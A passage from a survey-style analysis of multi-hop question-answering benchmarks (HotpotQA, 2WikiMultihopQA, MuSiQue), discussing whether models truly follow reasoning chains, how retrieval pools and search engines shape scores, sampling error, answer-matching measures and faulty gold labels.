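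Some questions have no complete chain in their gold paragraphs. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to turn the gold paragraphs into triples, then searched these for a path to the answer. It found no path for 3.1% of HotpotQA's validation questions, 7.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA's and 14.2% of MuSiQue's. The model may have missed some triples, but where the chain is incomplete, no reader can support every step from the text.

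### Sub-questions on HotpotQA

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether three leading multi-hop systems could also answer the sub-questions of 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA's development set. A program split each question in two and identified the bridge entity. Annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that needed only one hop.

One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. A system answered the whole question correctly, but when asked for the film, it named *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film among the distractors. It could have found the year by matching the band's name.

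| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 23.0% | 31.3% | 26.7% |
| right | right | wrong | 9.7% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| right | wrong | right | 17.9% | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| right | wrong | wrong | 7.5% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| wrong | right | right | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| wrong | at least one wrong | | 37.0% | 33.9% | 43.2% |

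Systems failed at least one sub-question for 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. These figures use exact match, which counts "City of Angels" as wrong when the reference answer is "City of Angels (film)". With a looser rule that accepts such near matches, the range is 38% to 49%.

Not all of these failures come from skipping a hop. The second sub-question names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the whole question, so skipping a hop wouldn't explain why a system gets the whole question right and this sub-question wrong. More likely, the system had trained on long questions and handled the short one badly. Systems got the second sub-question wrong in 16% to 30% of the cases where they answered the whole question correctly. In about 30% to 34% of those cases, they got the second sub-question right and the first one wrong, as they would if they had skipped the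 first hop.

The reverse case, with both sub-questions right and the whole question wrong, made up only 3.0% to 4.9% of all questions. Systems that answered both sub-questions correctly usually answered the whole question correctly too. But knowing the bridge entity made surprisingly little difference. By exact match, the systems got the first sub-question right in 56% to 61% of cases where they got the whole question right, and in 52% to 59% where they got it wrong. The looser rule widens the gap to between 7 and 11 points, which is still small for a step the answer supposedly depends on.

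Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the test to large language models in *CofCA*. They rewrote 300 Wikipedia passages with invented facts, had a model write questions of two to four hops with their sub-questions, and added 900 questions from the three benchmarks. GPT-4 followed a correct chain in only 36.3% of cases. This figure covers all questions, including those GPT-4 got wrong, so it is comparable to the top row of the table, not to the figures of 49.8% to 60.4%.

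A related check needs no reference answers for the steps. *Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer with the one it reaches through the sub-questions, and treats disagreement as a warning. Agreement is less informative, because both answers can differ from the reference. For example, one model was asked which place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is. It correctly named Oregon and answered "Coastal mountains" both ways, but the reference is "the Coast Range".

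### Errors in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so researchers can examine the steps without asking for them separately. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, annotators examined the steps of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The six models answered 240 questions sampled from the three benchmarks, giving 1,440 answers. The study kept 1,080 of these after removing questions whose answer was missing from the text.

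The annotators counted each new document that a model used as one hop and compared the total with the number intended. This gives seven categories:

| Hops used | Category |
|---|---|
| as many as intended | all correct |
| as many as intended | some wrong |
| too few | those used are correct |
| too few | some of those used are wrong |
| too many | irrelevant hops after the required ones |
| too many | irrelevant hops before or between the required ones |
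| any number | the model misread the question |

A separate label, overthinking, applies when a model adds needless details or checks the same fact more than twice. Overthinking was most common on MuSiQue, at 36.7% to 61.7% depending on the model, compared with 19.1% to 41.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.0% to 41.3% on HotpotQA.

Using too many hops was the most common error. On MuSiQue, the smallest Llama model's hops were fully correct for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. This share fell less for larger models, but even Claude added irrelevant hops before or between the required ones in 45% of four-hop questions. The four-hop percentages are consistent with a group of only 11 questions, in which case a single question would change them by nine points.

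The models did best on bridge-comparison questions, the type on which 2WikiMultihopQA's 2020 baseline had its lowest answer score. Their hops were fully correct in 94% to 100% of cases. The study suggests that models recognise familiar patterns in these questions, but another possible reason is that the templates spell out every lookup. On comparison questions, the models' hops were fully correct in only 50% to 68% of cases, and irrelevant hops accounted for 25% to 45% of the errors. Inference questions were hardest. The smallest Qwen model was fully correct on 10% of them and misread 30%, while Claude and the largest Llama model were correct on 50% to 55%.

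A model may open a distractor, discard it as unhelpful and move on, as a careful person might, so an irrelevant hop isn't necessarily a mistake. This may be why DeepSeek-R1 had very high answer accuracy on MuSiQue but far fewer fully correct chains. However, the study also reports that correct answers came almost exclusively from fully correct chains, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

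Annotating one MuSiQue answer took about four minutes, so the researchers also tried a language model as annotator. Its labels were less reliable on MuSiQue, which has the longest reasoning chains. Depending on which model wrote the answers, the annotator model agreed with people on 46.6% to 78.3% of the MuSiQue answers and 73.5% to 92.6% of the 2WikiMultihopQA answers.

### Accuracy at each step of a four-hop question

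*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to two-hop questions from MuSiQue to make 967 four-hop questions. At least one step in each question requires counting, arithmetic or a similar calculation, and people checked every sub-question and answer. The paper describes MuSiQue as lacking step-level annotations, although MuSiQue has sub-questions with answers. Omanic adds the calculations and gives four answer options for each step.

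One question leads from the play *Candida* to its author, Bernard Shaw, and then to Ireland. Separately, the reader works out that seven people can form 35 different committees of three. The last step is to find the Irish party that began 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael.

The models had to answer without supporting text. To score each step separately, Gu and colleagues gave the models the correct answers to the earlier steps. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned in writing, along with the product of the four step scores.

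| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

The product is the score a model would get if it needed every step and its errors were independent, as in MuSiQue's p^k calculation. The actual scores are five to seven points higher. Lucky guesses among four options could explain the difference, so these results provide little evidence of large-scale shortcuts.

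The last step is the hardest even when models are given the correct answers to the earlier steps. When models answered directly and used their own earlier answers, they got the last step wrong 33.0% of the time, 4.7 points more than when they were given the correct ones. Most last-step errors therefore did not come from earlier mistakes. The last step may be hard because it often combines two earlier results, as in the Fine Gael question.

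Gu and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many sub-questions a model had got wrong. When none were wrong, models that answered directly got only about 60% of the whole questions right, and written reasoning added 21.9 points. When three were wrong, written reasoning added nothing. They call this a "knowledge floor", because written reasoning helps a model combine facts it knows but can't supply the missing ones.

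### The worst-placed paragraph

When the text is supplied, a model can fail a step because it overlooks the paragraph it needs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions by moving each question's two gold paragraphs around a list of 18, treated as three blocks of six. The choice of block affected the results, but the distance between the gold paragraphs within a block had little effect.

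| Position of the gold paragraphs | Ministral-8B, EM | Qwen2.5-14B, EM |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first block | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| Both in the middle block | 18.7 | 28.2 |
| One in each | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Average of the first two rows | 24.2 | 31.9 |

When the two paragraphs were in different blocks, accuracy was closer to the result for the worse block. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Weakest Link Effect", since a well-placed paragraph can't make up for a badly placed one. The result is also modest evidence against shortcuts. If the last-hop paragraph is equally often in either block, a model that needed only that paragraph should score about the average of the two blocks' results, but both models scored below it.

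To separate finding the evidence from combining it, the researchers added an instruction naming the two gold paragraphs by number. When both were in the last block, the instruction raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points. They conclude that models mainly fail to notice evidence, though they acknowledge that the instruction also cuts the search from 18 paragraphs to 2. Failing to notice evidence can't be the only problem, because the models still scored between 19.6 and 44.7 when given only the gold paragraphs, and the strict scoring probably explains only 8 to 15 points of the shortfall.

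The same pattern appeared on 2WikiMultihopQA, where Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.0 on inference questions with the evidence in the first block and 10.3 with it in the last. All the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B did about as well with 18 paragraphs as with only the gold ones when it reasoned at length before answering, so position may matter less for current reasoning models.

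### Written steps and the actual route to the answer

A model's intermediate answers, right or wrong, don't prove whether it reasoned through the full question or took a shortcut. Tang and colleagues asked the sub-questions separately, which tests whether a system can do each step but not whether it did so when answering the full question. A system that can identify the film as *End of Days* may still have found 1999 by matching the band's name.

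A model writes its reasoning in the same run as its answer, but it can choose the answer first and then write a plausible path to it. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* cites causal analyses which found that such explanations are often justifications after the fact. A model can also correct itself. For example, it might first write *True Lies*, then change this when it finds that the Guns N' Roses song is on the soundtrack of *End of Days*. Scoring each step separately would record an error even though the reasoning ended up sound.

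A more direct test of whether answers depend on the written steps is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Kwon and colleagues trained a second model to check each step against the supplied paragraphs as the first model wrote it, and to explain any errors. On 3,000 questions from the three benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points over the best alternative, so the answers depended at least partly on the written steps. However, the feedback also included guidance on what to write next, so some of the gain may come from hints. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

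## Use in rating retrieval systems and search agents

Researchers now use the three benchmarks mainly to rank retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which find text for a language model to answer from, and search agents, which are language models that search in several rounds and decide when to stop. Both have to find the gold paragraphs before they can combine them, so their scores depend on the collection they search as well as on the questions.

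### A pool of about 10,000 paragraphs

Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, used a procedure that many later papers share. They took 1,000 random questions from each benchmark and pooled the gold and distractor paragraphs supplied with them, separately for each benchmark. Every system searched the whole pool for each question. The pools have 9,811 paragraphs for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue. A thousand questions come with about 10,000 paragraphs in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and 20,000 in MuSiQue, so roughly 40% of the paragraphs supplied in 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue must be repeats.

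The researchers first measured recall@5, the average share of a question's gold paragraphs that appear among the first five the system returns. They then had a language model answer the questions from the returned paragraphs and scored its answers by F1.

*SAG* (2026) describes a search system that links paragraphs while it searches. It uses the same three pools and traces the procedure back to IRCoT, an earlier method that alternates between reasoning and searching. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests systems on questions that a simulated user reveals clue by clue. It describes pools built from 1,000 questions as the common setting. *QueryFlow* (November 2026) still builds its HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA pools this way.

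HotpotQA's open-domain setting has more than five million paragraphs, about 500 times as many as the pool. If Wikipedia had 500 paragraphs on animals with a former name, a random sample the size of the pool would contain about one of them. The pool isn't a random sample, because it includes each question's own distractors, but the Lomako question's distractors are mostly nature reserves. A reader who searches the pool for an animal with a former name would therefore have a good chance of finding only the bonobo.

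Gutiérrez and colleagues compared their own system, HippoRAG 2, with simpler ones. Llama-3.3-70B answered the questions each time.

| Search method | HotpotQA, recall@5 | HotpotQA, F1 | 2WikiMultihopQA, recall@5 | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 | MuSiQue, recall@5 | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.3 | | 42.8 | | 26.1 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 74.8 | 63.4 | 65.3 | 51.2 | 43.5 | 28.8 |
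| Embedding model (NV-Embed-v2) | 94.5 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 61.5 | 69.7 | 45.7 |
| HippoRAG | 77.3 | 63.5 | 90.4 | 71.8 | 53.2 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.3 | 75.5 | 90.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 48.6 |

An embedding model turns the question and each paragraph into lists of numbers and returns the paragraphs whose numbers are closest to the question's. It searches only once, before the bridge entity is known, yet it found 94.5% of HotpotQA's gold paragraphs in the pool. When Yang and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia by word matching in 2018, the gold paragraphs ranked around 300th on average. Better search methods explain part of the improvement, but word matching also finds 74.8% of the gold paragraphs in the pool. HotpotQA with a pool this small therefore hardly tests whether a system can search in several rounds.

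HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 have a language model extract facts from every paragraph and connect paragraphs through the names they share, so a search can move from one paragraph to the next. On 2WikiMultihopQA, HippoRAG's F1 is 10 points above the embedding model's, but on HotpotQA it is 12 points below. A likely reason is that the program that generated 2WikiMultihopQA accepted a chain only if the first paragraph named the subject of the second. Names link paragraphs less reliably in MuSiQue, where HippoRAG also does worse than the embedding model.

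Some papers use different collections for different benchmarks, even within a single comparison. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), on choosing varied paragraphs, uses 80 to 120 candidates per HotpotQA question, all fetched from Wikipedia by an earlier system. For the other two benchmarks it uses only the supplied paragraphs, ten per question for 2WikiMultihopQA and about 20 for MuSiQue. In such a study, a method may do better on one benchmark than on another because of the number of candidates.

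*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) comes closer to a real search. It keeps the usual passage pool for MuSiQue, but it extends HotpotQA's bridge questions along Wikipedia links to chains of three to five pages and searches 554,812 passages to answer them. For its longer version of 2WikiMultihopQA, it searches 220,000 passages. The paper also says MuSiQue was built so that no question "can be answered from a single passage". This is too strong, since Trivedi and colleagues' own one-paragraph model had an F1 of 32.0 on it.

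### Where searches fail

As the 2018 baseline's open-domain scores showed, having to search lowers scores much more on bridge questions than on comparison questions, because a bridge question doesn't name the second thing to look up. This is a problem even with a small pool of paragraphs. For example, one MuSiQue question asks which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in. The embedding model ranked the paragraph on Hort first, followed by paragraphs on Horton Park in Saint Paul and on Hertfordshire, which have little in common with the question except a similar-looking name. HippoRAG 2 used the extracted fact that Hort was born in Montebello and ranked the paragraph on Montebello, New York, third.

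#### Missing evidence and wrong answers

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) sorted by question type the failures of a system that splits a question, selects paragraphs and then looks for any it has missed. The test used GPT-4o and 500 questions per benchmark. Of the HotpotQA questions for which the system missed at least one gold paragraph, 90.4% were bridge questions. Bridge questions make up 80% of the development set, so if the sample had the same mix, the system was about 2.4 times as likely to fail on a bridge question as on a comparison question. On 2WikiMultihopQA, compositional and inference questions accounted for 77% of the failures but only 54% of the development set, so under the same assumption the system was about 2.8 times as likely to fail on them as on the other types.

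The HotpotQA ratio is rough because it rests on at most nine failed comparison questions. Average recall was 90.9%, so the system can have missed evidence for at most 91 of the 500 questions, and 9.6% of those failures were comparison questions.

Nahid and Rafiei describe their setting as open-domain, but the system chose from the ten or twenty paragraphs supplied with each question. That makes the result more interesting in one respect, because bridge questions were harder even with only eight distractors to rule out. It also means that the recall of 90.9% can't be compared with HippoRAG 2's 96.3%, which came from a pool about a thousand times as large. (HippoRAG 2 also returned five paragraphs, while PRISM kept 2.7 on average.)

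About 37% of the system's wrong answers on HotpotQA, 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 54% on MuSiQue came after it had found every gold paragraph. The system also correctly answered 42.6% of the HotpotQA questions for which it had missed a gold paragraph, compared with 24.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 15.2% on MuSiQue. Nahid and Rafiei attribute these correct answers to redundant evidence, though GPT-4o could also have remembered or guessed the missing fact. On this measure, the benchmarks rank in the same order as in the 2021 tests with a one-paragraph model.

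#### 100 errors on MuSiQue

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to decide when to search a Wikipedia index. Each search used word matching and returned three results. The agent answered 348 of 500 MuSiQue questions wrong. Two annotators sorted 100 of these wrong answers into categories, agreeing on 87 before they discussed the rest.

| Cause of the error | Two hops (45 errors) | Three hops (35) | Four hops (20) | All |
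|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned unhelpful paragraphs | 21 | 17 | 10 | 48 |
| The agent dropped the needed fact from its notes | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| The agent wrote a poor search query | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| The agent combined correct facts wrongly | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| The agent had the right notes but gave a wrong answer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Poor queries become more common with more hops, as expected, since each query has to include the answer to the previous one. Unhelpful search results cause about half of the errors regardless of the number of hops. Together, the two causes account for 62% of the errors, whereas more than half of PRISM's wrong answers on MuSiQue came after a successful search. This is probably because Kumar and colleagues' agent had to search Wikipedia, while PRISM had to pick from 20 paragraphs that always included the right ones.

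Kumar and colleagues replaced the search engine and left the trained agent unchanged. Exact match on MuSiQue rose from 30.4 to 45.0 with a commercial search service, but only to 32.6 when the agent got five word-matching results at a time instead of three. The first gain, 14.6 points, is nearly twice the 8.3-point lead of their training method over the best competing one. A MuSiQue score can therefore depend more on the search engine than on the agent. A commercial service may also return web pages that reprint benchmark questions, which a fixed copy of Wikipedia wouldn't.

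### Rating agents by the searches they skip

Kumar and colleagues also credit an agent for not searching when it already knows the answer. Their agent made 1.57 searches per question on HotpotQA and 1.21 on 2WikiMultihopQA, while an agent trained with an earlier method, Search-R1, made 1.91 and 1.84. Questions in both benchmarks are meant to need at least two lookups, so the agent must have skipped some hops, even if one search can sometimes return both paragraphs.

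A question counts as within the model's knowledge if the untrained model answers it correctly without searching in at least one of five attempts. By this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model knew the answers to 24% of the questions from HotpotQA, 43% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 7% from MuSiQue.

Guessing alone could account for the figure for 2WikiMultihopQA. About 46% of its development questions are comparisons, and a coin toss would get a comparison right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, so pure guessing would put about 45% of the questions in the known group. A real model doesn't guess at random and must know some of the answers, but many of the searches it "didn't need" may have been for questions it got right by luck. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training of a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model with stricter labels that required three or five correct attempts, and its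 average score on five benchmarks changed by at most half a point. The loose label therefore doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, but it does make 2WikiMultihopQA a poor test of whether an agent knows when to search.

### Comparing recent scores

The table lists scores from 2025 and 2026 for systems that search. *ConRAG* in the table is a question-answering system from Wuhan University, unrelated to the ETH Zurich system of the same name cited in earlier sections. *DeepSieve* (2025) describes a system that sends each sub-question to a different source.

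| Source | Model | Text searched | Measure | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | pool | F1 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 48.6 |
| *DeepSieve* | DeepSeek-V3 | pool | F1 | 61.6 | 68.4 | 46.8 |
| Jenkins and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | pool | F1 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 65.1 |
| *ConRAG* (Wuhan) | GPT-4o-mini | pool | contains the reference | 61.3 | 74.2 | 38.9 |
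| *ConRAG* (Wuhan) | Gemma-4-31B | pool | contains the reference | 68.4 | 82.9 | 49.4 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search | Wikipedia index | EM, slightly relaxed | 47.9 | 48.3 | 30.4 |

Most of the differences between the rows don't show which search method is better. The models differ, so a higher score may come from a model that reads better or has memorized more. The last row also uses a larger collection and a stricter measure. (Kumar and colleagues relaxed exact match for multi-word answers, accepting a longer answer that includes the reference.) The two rows for the Wuhan system differ only in the model, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemma-4-31B added 7 to 11 points.

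A method with the same name can score very differently in two papers. HippoRAG had an F1 of 71.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA when Gutiérrez and colleagues ran it and 58.9 in *DeepSieve*, although both used pools from 1,000 questions. GraphRAG, another system that connects facts, scored 38.5 on MuSiQue in the first paper and 9.7 in the second. DeepSieve's own 68.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA is 9.5 points above the HippoRAG score in the same paper but 3.4 points below the one Gutiérrez and colleagues reported. The two teams used different language models and probably different search settings.

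Systems also differ in whether they were trained on the benchmarks. *QueryFlow* trains on 20,000 questions from each of the three, while Kumar and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but held out MuSiQue. Such training matters most for 2WikiMultihopQA because it has a limited set of templates. On that benchmark, Nahid and Rafiei report an F1 of 57.0 for their untrained system and 77.3 for CoRAG, which was trained for the task, and they suggest that training is one reason for the gap.

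#### Sampling error

Comparisons are clearest when one paper tests two methods with the same model, pool, questions and measure, but even then small differences may be due to chance. *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 (four points on the usual scale) for the mean F1 on 1,000 questions. For exact match near 50, the margin is about three points in either direction with 1,000 questions and more than four with 500. A smaller difference can be reliable when both systems answer the same questions, because a hard question is often hard for both. Checking this requires each system's result on every question, not just the two averages.

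By this standard, HippoRAG 2's lead of 0.2 over the embedding model on HotpotQA is too small to be meaningful, while its lead of 9.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA is reliable. The averages alone don't settle whether its lead of 2.9 on MuSiQue is. Kumar and colleagues trained each agent three times, and scores varied by less than a point. But all three runs answered the same 500 questions, so this variation doesn't include the effect of which questions were sampled. They also tested the agents on the full development sets, where the average gain was 6.6 points, compared with 6.7 on the samples.

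#### Correct answers in other words

The choice of measure can change how useful a search method appears. The Wuhan researchers report each result twice, once by whether the output contains the reference answer and once by a language model's judgment.

| GPT-4o-mini with | HotpotQA, contains | HotpotQA, judged | 2WikiMultihopQA, contains | 2WikiMultihopQA, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 38.7 | 36.3 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
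| one plain search | 43.2 | 53.1 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| LightRAG, a graph-based system | 47.8 | 57.7 | 43.1 | 36.3 |

On HotpotQA, a plain search adds 4.5 points by containment and 16.8 when judged. The judge probably accepted many correct answers that were shorter than the reference or in a different form, such as "Salma Hayek" for "Salma Hayek Pinault". On 2WikiMultihopQA, LightRAG ties with the plain search by containment but is almost 6 points behind it when judged. One reason may be that the containment test accepts outputs that name both candidates in a comparison. The many yes/no questions are another risk, because a test that matches letters rather than whole words would find the answer "no" in "I do not know".

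Exact match and F1 have the opposite problem. When Nahid and Rafiei gave GPT-4o only the marked supporting facts from HotpotQA, it scored 64.8 on exact match and 77.8 on F1. They gave it no worked examples, so it had little indication of the answer format the benchmark expects. Even weak models made few errors on the HotpotQA questions that Vendrow and colleagues had cleaned, which suggests that wording and faulty reference answers account for much of GPT-4o's shortfall.

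### Faults in the labels

Reusing the benchmarks for new tasks sometimes reveals faults in them. *ConRAG*, from ETH Zurich, turns MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA questions into a task in which a system gets the first and last entity of a chain and has to find the links in between. The paper also checks whether the gold paragraphs contain the names at both ends of each link. At least one link failed this check in 312 of MuSiQue's 2,066 chain questions (15%), compared with 1.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA's.

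In MuSiQue, 186 questions had missing bridge entities, 163 had no gold paragraph containing the entity that the chain starts from, and 6 had missing answers. Some questions had more than one of these faults. The 163 may be an overcount because a language model picked out the starting entity for part of the dataset, and it chose correctly in 92 of 100 manually checked cases. A paragraph can also refer to the entity by another name, which a search for the original name would miss.

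The 1.4% for 2WikiMultihopQA is almost certainly too low, because matching names can't detect cases like the paragraph on Rakel Dink. Ho and colleagues found a much higher share by reading training questions, and so did Kwon and colleagues by searching for complete chains. On MuSiQue, Kwon and colleagues' share is close to the 15% from matching names, although the two studies looked for different things and used different sets of questions.

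These faults lower the score a system can reach from the text alone. When the ETH Zurich researchers removed the 312 questions, the share of correct links their system recovered rose from 28.4% to 32.4%. The faults can also affect rankings, because they favour models that have memorised the missing facts.

The marked chain may also not be the only valid one. For a MuSiQue or 2WikiMultihopQA question, the new task might be to find how Mickey Mouse and Walt Disney are related. The reference goes through Minnie Mouse, so an answer that goes through Ub Iwerks, who drew the first sketches of Mickey, scores zero. For the ETH Zurich system, the researchers found such alternatives in 70 of 1,000 MuSiQue questions and 58 of 1,000 2WikiMultihopQA questions. Accepting them changed the scores but not the ranking of the systems. Recall@5 has the same weakness, because it gives no credit for an unmarked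 paragraph that states the same fact.
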